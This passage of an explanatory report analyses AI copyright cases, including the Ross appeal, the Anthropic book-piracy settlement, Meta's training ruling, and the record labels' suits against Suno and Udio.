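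Ross relied on the Google Books ruling, but the judges thought that case was different because Google's search tool did not replace reading a book and could lead people to buy one. Ross also cited cases in which courts had let companies copy software. In one, a game maker copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. It had no other practical way to get at the parts of the code that copyright does not protect. Ross, however, could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had, and the judges wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

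If Ross had insisted on permission first, it would have had to do without the headnotes, because Thomson Reuters would not sell it a licence. If writing each question from the opinion alone had taken a lawyer an extra fifteen minutes, at $100 an hour, the 25,000 memos would have cost an additional $625,000. The real cost could have been higher, because the writers would also have had to find the best passage without Westlaw's links. It would still have been a modest price for avoiding a federal copyright suit, although Ross might have reached the market later.

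The appeals court judges thought the nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, since they are published and largely factual. They disagreed with Bibas about the amount copied, which he had counted in Ross's favour because its customers did not receive the headnotes. The judges found that Ross had taken more than it needed, since it could have used the free opinions. They added that each headnote is a complete work, so its tiny share of Westlaw did not help Ross.

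Ross's own marketing considerably weakened its case on the last fair use factor, the effect on the market. The company ran advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw and charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped that customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Start-ups normally tell customers and investors that they will replace the market leader, but doing so hurt Ross because it had trained its product on the leader's work.

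Thomson Reuters (2025) also argued that Ross had harmed the market for licensing Westlaw's content. Its refusal to license Ross did not contradict this argument, because copyright owners are allowed to choose whom they license. According to Brinsa, the court decided the market factor against Ross because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that losing would hold back AI development, but this did not change the result.

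### Critics and defenders of the ruling

The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely read, supported Ross. Its main objection concerns the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. For example, there are not many clear ways to say that a landlord may not charge for ordinary wear and tear. Without the doctrine, the first person to write such a sentence would in effect own the idea.

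Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) found it almost impossible to see creativity in any individual headnote, describing the headnotes as copied judicial text with some basic paraphrasing. Bibas had held that merger did not apply because there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance replied that he had misunderstood the doctrine, because almost any sentence can be reworded. It repeated this argument in a brief to the appeals court. Dave Hansen wrote in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeals judges had got merger wrong and done fair use a disservice.

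The objection has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, and accuracy leaves them little freedom. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling. Ross's expert had picked out the batch they came from because the memo questions tracked the headnotes rather than the opinions, so Westlaw's editors had evidently found another way to say the same thing. Still, two wordings are not many, and a court that took merger more seriously might have protected fewer of the headnotes.

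Several newer legal research companies also backed Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). The Copyright Alliance (2025) argued in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters that widespread copying of this kind would harm both Westlaw's market and the public. A company that can copy a rival's summaries for free has little reason to pay editors to write its own.

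### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit. The largest suits against generative AI companies are in New York and California, where judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, and that lawyers expect someone to test the ruling's reach soon. Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that legal summaries are less creative than much of the material in the other suits, and that Ross competed more directly with the company it copied.

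The reasoning about purpose is the part of the ruling most likely to influence other cases. The judges focused on what the finished product does rather than on the training itself. A company that trains a legal assistant on another publisher's legal commentary would have trouble distinguishing itself from Ross, even if its assistant writes new sentences. The same reasoning could hurt a company whose chatbot answers questions about the news after training on newspapers. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot trained on novels, because most people don't use the chatbot to read fiction. Both California judges found that kind of training highly transformative.

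Developers of large models can also argue that they needed the works they copied. Ross could have used free judicial opinions instead, while no free collection of text matches the variety of modern books and journalism. This argument is weaker where the owner sells training licences, since a developer can pay for the same text.

Not every plaintiff will have evidence as good as Thomson Reuters had. Ross's advertisements named Westlaw as the product it wanted to replace, and some Westlaw customers switched to Ross. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as a cheaper alternative to The New York Times, so the newspaper has to use traffic figures and expert testimony to prove that the two compete.

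## Anthropic: the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books

Ross Intelligence closed before any judge had ruled on its defence, but Anthropic could afford to keep litigating. In June 2025 it won a ruling that training its models on books was lawful. Two months later it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the millions of books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

### How Anthropic collected its books

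Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company downloaded pirated books. In January or February 2021 Ben Mann, one of the founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, or website that offers pirated books and papers. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup wrote that Mann and the company knew the books were pirated.

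Anthropic could have bought the books from many places, but Alsup concluded that it pirated them to avoid what Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the "legal/practice/business slog". As it trained more models, Anthropic became convinced that using books was the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, because customers wanted Claude to write well and books contain good writing. It could have done without books by paying staff to write examples and buying more computing power.

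Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but didn't keep the conversations going. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached a deal if he had, as another large technology company soon did with a major publisher.

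Turvey's team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The scans went into the same "research library" as the pirated files, and Anthropic planned to keep everything there forever, including books it had decided never to train on.

### Acquiring a book and using it

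The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that it had made all its copies for one purpose, training, so one fair use defence covered them all. Judge William Alsup disagreed, and on June 23, 2025, he ruled separately on three kinds of copy.

Alsup held that the copies Anthropic made to train its models were fair use, and called the training "exceedingly transformative". He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorized the books, but the authors did not claim that Claude had ever shown a user their text, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. He said the authors could bring a different case if infringing text ever reached users. He also rejected their claim to lost licence fees, reasoning that the Copyright Act did not entitle them to a market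 for training licences, even if one developed.

Alsup found that the scans of bought books were fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each paper copy, destroyed it, and replaced it with one digital copy that it did not share. He treated this as a change of format that saved space and made the books searchable.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that all four factors counted against it. A student who steals a textbook has still stolen it, even if they use it to write an original essay that infringes nothing. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a research purpose does not entitle anyone to "take any textbook you want". Alsup doubted that downloading a book from a pirate site could ever be justified if the book was on sale, but he did not have to decide this, because Anthropic had kept pirated books that it never trained on. Buying a copy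 later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

Anthropic also weakened its own argument by claiming that it needed the pirated copies for training while resisting disclosure of which ones it had trained on. Alsup held the missing evidence against it. For the purposes of the ruling, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith but argued that this did not matter to fair use. Alsup did not base his decision on bad faith, but he noted that it would matter at trial, where a jury would decide whether the infringement was wilful.

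The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argued that Alsup had glossed over market harm and misread the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, but approved of his conclusions about the pirated library. The scope of his ruling on training is also open to argument. Alsup applied it to the training copies without separating bought books from pirated ones, and Anthropic had trained models on both. The authors' lawyers later described it as covering books that Anthropic had bought and scanned.

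### How a class action changed the stakes

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over six pirated books by three authors. At the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, statutory damages would have been $900,000, far less than either side would have spent on lawyers.

On July 17, 2025, Alsup certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Judges often refuse to certify classes in copyright cases because each work raises its own questions about ownership and registration. Alsup avoided many of these questions by limiting the class to books that had a standard identifying number, such as an ISBN, and that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in good time. Anthropic had also downloaded the pirate libraries' catalogues, which listed titles, authors and ISBNs, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could match them to registrations.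 The class covered LibGen and PiLiMi but not Books3.

The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so most of them, including duplicates and books whose owners had not registered in time, added nothing to the bill. The statutory damages at stake before and after certification were:

| | $750 a work (minimum) | $30,000 a work (maximum if not wilful) | $150,000 a work (wilful maximum) |
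|---|---|---|---|
| Six books by the three named authors | $4,500 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| 482,460 works in the class | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72.4 billion |

A jury was unlikely to award $72.4 billion, and a judge might have cut an award of that size as unconstitutional. But a company that saw a 2% chance of it would expect to lose more than $1.4 billion from that possibility alone. Unless Anthropic could defeat the claim at trial or on appeal, it would owe at least $362 million.

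To stop the trial, which Alsup had set for December 1, 2025, Anthropic asked him for permission to appeal, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class ruling, and asked both courts to pause the case. Alsup refused a pause on August 11. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court that certification put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits. The timing of the negotiations supports that complaint. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the authors' lawyers, reports that the two sides began mediation in late May 2025 but failed to agree. They resumed in August, after certification, and signed a term sheet on August 25.

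The authors had reasons to settle too. The Ninth Circuit might have broken up the class, or the downloads might have been ruled fair use on appeal, leaving them with nothing. Alsup thought they had a strong case on the downloading but were not certain to win.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The settlement comes to about $3,109 for each listed work, roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, and Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work above that number. Anthropic had the chance to add titles to the list, and could have settled claims over another 17,540 works at no extra cost. The authors' lawyers take the fact that the list stayed below 500,000 as evidence that it was nearly complete.

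Anthropic pays in four instalments:

- $300 million after Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025
- $300 million after final approval in July 2026
- $450 million, which it paid on August 19, 2026
- $450 million by September 25, 2027, or sooner if it completes a qualifying round of fundraising

Interest accrues on the last two payments. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, and confirm in writing that it has. It has 30 days after final judgment to do this, or longer if it has a legal duty to preserve the files as evidence, which may apply because other suits are still pending. Anthropic does not have to delete any model.

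In return, the owners of listed works give up their claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over what Anthropic does after that date. Owners of unlisted books keep all their claims.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she counted 54 objections or comments and overruled all the objections. Many objectors thought the payment was too small. Authors Alliance explained that they were comparing it with the $150,000 maximum, and Martínez-Olguín replied that their objection ignored the risk of losing. Others wanted her to add unregistered books, or to order Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources. She ruled that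 these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and by April claims had been filed for more than 91% of the listed works.

The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, less than the $300 million they first requested and the $187.5 million they requested later. The award is 3.75 times the value of the hours they had worked or expected to work.

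No author or publisher appealed in time. According to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), the only two appeals came from law firms left out of the fee award. Cader (2026) notes in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* that two of the firms worded their notice as an appeal against the whole judgment, although they said they meant to focus on fees. Both sides treat the appeals as limited to fees. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that both sides agree the deal has taken effect, unless a court allows a late appeal.

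The settlement administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of November 23, 2026, for the first payments, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that money was reaching authors that week. The first instalment is about $2,200 for each of the 449,731 works that owners claimed. By default, authors and publishers split the money evenly for most books other than educational ones, so a novelist with a traditional contract gets about $1,100 now. Roughly $930 more per work should follow Anthropic's last payment.

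Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling. Other judges may follow it or ignore it.

### Why Meta won with similar books

Meta had also used shadow libraries. According to Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the company first tried to license books for its Llama models and discussed spending up to $100 million, but found that many publishers did not hold the necessary rights, which had stayed with the authors. After the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta gave up on licences and trained on books from LibGen. Later it downloaded more from Anna's Archive, the group behind PiLiMi.

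Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on training, mainly because the authors lacked evidence of market harm. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloads together with the training they served. He said that piracy could count against Meta if its downloads had helped to keep the pirate sites going, but the authors had not shown this. He left open their claim that Meta distributed their books through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others.

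The two cases came out differently partly because of their facts. Anthropic's staff had written that they would keep the books forever, for general purposes, and the company kept titles it had no plan to train on. This made it easy for Alsup to find a second use besides training. But Alsup also doubted that pirating a book on sale could ever be excused, even if the developer trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. Under that view, Meta would probably have lost too.

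Meta also faced much smaller potential damages. Chhabria ruled before any class had been certified, so if Meta had lost, it would have owed damages only for the works of thirteen authors. Anthropic faced billions in potential damages because its case had both a ruling against the pirated library and a certified class. If another judge in the same court had heard the case, Anthropic might have paid nothing for the same conduct.

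### Later suits against Anthropic

The settlement covers only the books on the list, and plaintiffs with other works have since copied the approach that succeeded in *Bartz*. In December 2025, John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies. They are suing individually, arguing that class settlements let AI companies dispose of valuable claims cheaply. If they win, each could ask for up to $150,000 per work, about fifty times what the class receives for each.

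Music publishers have been suing Anthropic since 2023 over the use of song lyrics in training and in Claude's output. After the *Bartz* case revealed the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, the publishers tried to add a piracy claim, but the judge refused because they should have investigated sooner. In January 2026 Concord, Universal Music and others filed a separate suit, which accuses Anthropic of using BitTorrent to download songbooks and sheet music and names Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside the company. The suit covers more than 20,000 songs, and the publishers say damages could exceed $3 billion, the statutory maximum for wilful infringement of 20,000 works. At the price per work in the *Bartz* settlement, the same songs would cost about $62 million.

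A claim about acquisition helps these plaintiffs because it does not depend on whether training is fair use. They need evidence of where the files came from, which a company's download records can provide. Record labels have made a similar claim against the music generator Suno, alleging that it copied recordings from YouTube by stream ripping.

### Whether the price was worth paying

On September 2, 2025, three days before the two sides signed the full settlement agreement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and that its annualized revenue was more than $5 billion. The settlement, payable over two years, was therefore about 12% of that round, or less than four months' revenue. If waiting for permission would have reduced Anthropic's later value by even 1%, it would have lost $1.8 billion, more than the settlement.

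Anthropic also benefited from the delay before it was sued. When Mann downloaded LibGen in June 2021, the company had raised only $124 million, and even the statutory minimum for the works on the final list, $362 million, would have bankrupted it. By the time anyone sued, it had a successful product and investors willing to pay for the mistake. This fits Schmidt's advice to students that founders should hire lawyers once the product has taken off.

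The weakness of this reading is that it assumes piracy made Anthropic faster. In the settlement, the company stated that none of the models it had released commercially was trained on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. The court record shows that it did train models on parts of both. Both can be true if those were internal models, which engineers used to test how different mixtures of books affected the results. These experiments may have been valuable, since they helped persuade Anthropic that books were worth having, but $1.5 billion is a lot to pay for them. The statement also leaves out Books3, so it does not rule out that Claude was trained on pirated books from that collection.

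Buying the books would have cost far less than the settlement. If a second-hand copy and its scanning cost $20 together, all 482,460 listed works would have cost under $10 million, less than a hundredth of the settlement. Seven million copies would have cost $140 million, which Anthropic could not afford in 2021, but it did not need that many. Alsup estimated that a model trained on a mixture of books and other text needs hundreds of thousands of books, and 300,000 would have cost $6 million. Anthropic also had time to buy them, because it did not release Claude until March 2023, more than two years after the first download.

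Buying the books would not have prevented every lawsuit, and Anthropic would still have had to pay lawyers for years. The authors also challenged the scanning and the training. Although nobody could be sure in 2021 how a judge would rule on either claim, Anthropic won both.

Licensing every book, as a strict permission-first approach would require, might have cost more than the settlement, while buying second-hand copies would probably have cost far less. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors half of a $5,000 fee for letting a technology company train on a title for three years. At that rate, licensing the works listed in the settlement would have cost $2.4 billion. However, one publisher's selected titles are a poor guide to the price of half a million books, many of them long out of print, and a developer would not need them all.

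Turvey's team at Anthropic was buying print books in 2024, before the authors sued, and by then the company had doubts about its pirated copies. Deleting those copies would not have undone the infringement, but it would have weakened the authors' evidence that Anthropic had built a permanent library.

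## Suno and Udio: music generators trained on unlicensed recordings

Antonio Rodriguez, a partner at the venture capital firm Matrix Partners, invested in the music generator Suno knowing that record labels might sue it. He told Rolling Stone that this was "the risk we had to underwrite", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno could get sued by the record business*. He said he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because the company needed to build its product "without the constraints".

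Suno opened to the public in 2023 without the limits found in the licences that labels later sold to AI companies. Under those licences, users can download few songs or none, and artists decide whether anyone may use their voices. A Suno user typed a description, such as Afrobeat with a flute at 90 beats a minute, and received a finished song seconds later. The company started 2024 with about a dozen employees. By May, ten million people had tried Suno, and investors valued it at about $500 million. Its smaller rival Udio, whose founders included former Google researchers, offered a similar service.

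### Three labels and two copyrights

Record labels can threaten a company with billions in damages without a class action, unlike the authors who sued Anthropic, because one label can claim statutory damages on tens of thousands of registered works. Universal, Sony and Warner control most of the world's recorded music by revenue, and their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, can organise a joint suit.

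Music companies can also restrict where a generator's customers release their music. People usually need a distributor to put their songs on Spotify. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that in April 2026 Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, blocked music made with Suno.

US law gives music generators one advantage. A song normally has two copyrights, one in the recording, which a label usually owns, and one in the composition (the tune and the words), which a publisher controls. The recording copyright does not stop anyone from imitating the sound of a record, as long as they do not reuse the record itself. A Suno track that sounds just like a 1975 soul single may therefore infringe nothing that the label owns. The labels built their case on the copies that Suno and Udio made for training.

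In June 2024 the three labels sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. They asked the courts to bar further training on their recordings and award up to $150,000 for each recording infringed, but Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* notes that the labels did not mention a preliminary injunction. Both services stayed open. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, defended its technology as "transformative". In its answer to the lawsuit, Suno admitted training on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels' own.

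### What Udio's users lost

Universal and Udio settled on October 29, 2025. Chan reported in *Universal Music and AI song generator Udio settle lawsuit* that the deal combined a "compensatory legal settlement" with licences for recordings and compositions. The companies did not disclose the sum.

Udio immediately stopped its customers from downloading songs they had already made. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* describes an exodus of frustrated users. Udio reopened downloads for two days in early November so that people could save their old songs. Since then, new songs have had to stay on Udio's platform, an arrangement known as a "walled garden", so customers can no longer use Udio to make theme music for a podcast, for example.

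In return, Universal and Udio promised a subscription service on which fans could customise and share music by Universal's artists. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) gave 2026 as the launch year. On September 9, 2026, more than ten months after users had given up downloads, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, was still describing Udio's new service as forthcoming, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*.

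Udio had little bargaining power because it had about 25 employees, fewer users than Suno and less money. It has since signed licences with Warner, the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, which represents independent labels, but Sony has not settled. In June 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to a case that by then covered 333. Three weeks later Sony filed a new suit over 30,117 recordings, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reported. Statutory damages for that many works would range from $22.6 million to about $4.5 billion.

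### What Suno gave up and what it kept

Suno settled with Warner in November 2025, and its users lost less than Udio's. TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* sets out the terms. People on the free plan can play and share their songs but can no longer download them, while paying subscribers can download songs up to a monthly limit. Artists can choose whether Suno may use their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner.

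Suno also agreed to replace its models with licensed ones. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the settlement required Suno to retire all its earlier models, which it did when it released v6 on September 9, 2026. Users who liked the older models can no longer use them. Suno calls v6 its best model so far. It can change a single line of a lyric on request, and a smaller version is free. Suno now shares part of its revenue with Warner and its other licensing partners.

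Suno kept its customers at least until it changed models. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, reported that more than 100 million people had used it and that it had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. The revenue figure dates from February, seven months before Suno retired the old models, so it doesn't show how many subscribers stayed afterwards.

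Investors did not seem to mind the lawsuits. Suno raised $250 million in the autumn of 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion, and $400 million in June 2026 at $5.4 billion. Its valuation rose almost elevenfold in about two years while the labels were suing. On paper, Rodriguez was right to take the risk, though his fund makes money only if Suno can sell shares at such a price before or despite a bad ruling. When Lazarus asked Amy Wu Martin, who led Menlo Ventures' investment, what would happen if Suno lost in court and had to pay the music industry a cut of the tracks its users generate, she declined to engage.

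One reason for the calm may be that the labels' original suit named only 560 recordings. Even at the maximum of $150,000 each, Suno would owe $84 million, a little over three months' revenue.

### The suit over 60,202 recordings

The labels say they named so few recordings because Suno would not tell them what it had trained on. Once the lawsuit gave them access to the training data, they searched it with Audible Magic, which recognises recordings by their sound. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reports that in May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 recordings, which they called a small fraction of the matches. Suno accused them of a standard industry tactic of suing over a few sample works and then adding many more just before the deadline.

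On August 18 Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused the request because the delay would probably harm Suno's defence, but he suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one a month later, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Suno's possible bill varies enormously with what a court decides:

| Price per recording | Total for 60,202 recordings |
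|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $45 million |
| $3,109 (Anthropic's price per book) | $187 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $1.8 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $9.0 billion |

The highest figure is more than Suno is worth, so the labels could never collect it in full. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026), the labels hope a stronger case and larger potential damages will push Suno to accept a licence on their terms, which would probably require changes to its product.

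### Stream ripping

The other addition to the labels' case concerns whether Suno got its music by stream ripping, which means saving a copy of audio or video from a service that only licenses streaming. YouTube hides the address of each audio file behind a rolling cipher, a code that it changes often. A listener's browser decodes the address and plays the file, while a free program called YT-DLP can decode it and save the file.

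The labels first tried to add this claim in September 2025, soon after Anthropic agreed to pay for books it had pirated. Suno has since admitted in court that it used YT-DLP to take training audio from YouTube, but it denies that this was illegal.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break a digital lock that controls *access* to a work, but not one that only prevents *copying*, although it bans trading in tools for breaking copying locks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reported Suno's argument that the labels were conflating the two. The argument has some force because anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube for free. The labels reply that the cipher controls access to the file itself, which an ordinary listener never receives as a download. In August 2026, Saylor found the claim plausible enough to go ahead,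 but he said that deciding it would require a closer look at how the cipher and Suno's tools work.

If Suno broke an access lock, as the labels claim, it could win on fair use and still owe money, since some US courts have held that fair use does not excuse circumvention. The penalty is at most $2,500 for each act. At that rate, one act for each of the 60,202 recordings would come to about $150 million, much less than the potential copyright damages. The labels can also use the claim to argue that Suno started from pirated copies, and pirated copies hurt Anthropic's defense in its copyright case.

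### When a fair use ruling could come

Suno will argue that its training is fair use because the public never saw the copies and the copying produced new songs. It cites the two California rulings on books. But Suno's users listen to its output as songs, which is also the purpose of the original recordings, and the appeals court in the Ross Intelligence case counted a shared purpose of this kind against the defendant.

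The labels also argue market dilution, citing figures from the streaming service Deezer that show AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. Those figures measure supply, and most uploads find few listeners, so the labels will need evidence that AI music takes plays or money away from their recordings. Suno accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

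PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that, under the new schedule in the 2024 case, expert reports are due on January 28, 2027, and motions for a ruling without trial on June 22. A decision on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, more than three years after the labels sued. On October 30, 2026, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit, which covers 60,202 recordings, until he has ruled on the 560 in the 2024 case.

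### The Munich judgment

A German court has already ruled against Suno. GEMA, the royalty society that won a case against OpenAI in Munich in 2025, sued Suno over six well-known songs. It prompted Suno with each song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and argued that the output closely resembled the original. GEMA had supplied the lyrics, so their reappearance proved nothing, but it said the model could only have reproduced the tunes by memorising them.

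Suno replied that the model holds only mathematical patterns, that GEMA's prompts were mainly responsible for the resulting songs, and that American fair use law covered the training. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, a law firm's summary, the court held that storing the songs in the model was unlawful copying and that delivering them to users infringed the separate right to make works available to the public. The court ordered Suno to stop using the works without consent, disclose information and pay damages.

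The judgment is not final. Suno disagrees with it and is considering an appeal (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). The order covers only six songs, but GEMA could repeat the experiment with any famous tune in its catalogue. Suno retired the models less than six weeks after the judgment, so the ban may matter less to it than the damages, unless v6 can reproduce the songs too.

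### Other claims against Suno

Several other rightsholders have sued. *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) describes most of the cases, and *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports the November suits.

| Who sued | When | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Koda, Danish royalty society | November 2025 | Copyright claim in Copenhagen |
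| Round Hill Music, publisher | August 17, 2026 | Also names the data-scraping firm Bright Data; damages could reach $1 billion or more |
| Jason Isbell and other musicians | September 1, 2026 | Proposed class action over names and likenesses |
| SOCAN, Canadian royalty society | September 2, 2026 | Claim in the Federal Court of Canada |
| Owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music | November 2026 | Two complaints over copying, circumvention and removal of rights information |

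The November complaints include Suno songs that the copyright owners say are infringing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, finds the examples compelling but thinks a court still needs to test the claims about where the training data came from. Anyone who owns a composition can object to a Suno song that repeats its melody, even if Suno generated every sound from scratch. This gives publishers a claim against Suno that labels, which own recordings, don't have.

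The musicians in Isbell's suit object to Suno's commercial use of their identities. Their claim does not depend on copyright, so fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, does not address it. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the country group The Chicks and 15 others joined the suit and that the judge refused to dismiss it. The owners of Presley's rights likewise accuse Suno of copying his voice.

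### Whether Suno can make its model clean by retraining

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors. Warner chose which of its recordings to provide, and Suno has begun adding music from BMG and from artists who take part through Believe. Brody said none of the data came from Universal or Sony. The other inputs were "user data" and what the team had learned from earlier versions.

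Universal and Sony call Suno's v6 model the "fruit of the poisonous tree", according to the Taiwanese news report *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026). They say Suno trained v6 on data from people's use of models it had built by mass copying, and that training a new model on the output of an infringing one launders the infringement instead of removing it.

Suno responds that the user data consists of preferences, not audio that users uploaded. Each time someone requests a song, Suno makes two versions and records which one the user prefers. If a user asks for a blues song and keeps the version with the slower guitar introduction, Suno learns something about introductions from data that contains no label's recording. But Suno could collect that data only because its older model, trained on the labels' recordings, was good enough to attract the user.

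The labels would have a better argument if Suno had trained v6 on songs that the old models generated. A new model can gain much of an older one's ability by training on its output, without its developer using the original recordings. Suno's account appears to rule this out. But its terms of service allow it to train on both user submissions and the output it generates for users, so the labels will presumably want to check the v6 training data themselves.

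Even then, the legal theory is new. "Fruit of the poisonous tree" comes from criminal procedure, where US courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, and copyright law has no settled equivalent. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant copied protected material, and a preference for slow introductions is not protected. The closest precedents are the Federal Trade Commission's model deletion orders, but those were not copyright cases.

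Brody's explanation of why v6 is better may cause Suno a different problem. He said that much of what improves a model is "actually not the data it is trained on" but engineering and tuning. If so, Universal and Sony can ask why Suno had to copy their recordings, much as the appeals judges asked why Ross had not used free court opinions. Suno could answer that the earlier copying taught it how to build v6, but that answer would support the labels' claim that v6 benefits from the old training.

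A developer that launched a model trained on unlicensed recordings can probably fix the training data problem by replacing it with a model trained on licensed music. This took Suno about ten months after its settlement with Warner. Retraining reduces the legal risk from future songs but not from past copying. Suno also still has the subscribers and preference data that the old models brought in, and the labels cannot easily take back those gains except through damages.

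### Klay and the licensed services

Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, sought licences before launching. It announced a partnership with Universal in October 2024 and about a year later became the first AI music service to sign with all three major labels, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025). Music Week's *Klay Vision signs AI licensing deals with all three major music companies* lists separate agreements with the labels' publishing arms, so Klay's licences cover the copyrights in both the recording and the composition. Klay plans a streaming service on which subscribers can remake songs with AI.

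Klay avoided the labels' lawsuits, but it had no product to sell while Suno was signing up 2 million subscribers. In September 2026, Kyncl still described Klay's and Udio's services as future launches. Waiting for permission has put Klay at least three years behind Suno's first public release. Klay may still gain if a court rules against Suno, but Suno already has the money to pay a large settlement and buy licences.

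It is also hard to know whether Klay would have got its licences without Suno and Udio, because the labels had a new reason to support a cautious company once two others had taken their recordings without asking. The labels now have several partners to choose from. On September 10, 2026, the day after v6 came out, Universal Music Group (2026) announced that it had licensed ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, to build a service for remixes and mashups of songs by participating artists. Spotify has licensed Universal's music for a similar tool.

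Universal's talks with Suno, by contrast, have reportedly stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Universal favours walled gardens, while Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios". Unlike Udio's paying customers, Suno's can still take their songs elsewhere. To get a licence from Universal, Suno might therefore have to give up the feature its subscribers pay for, as well as pay money.

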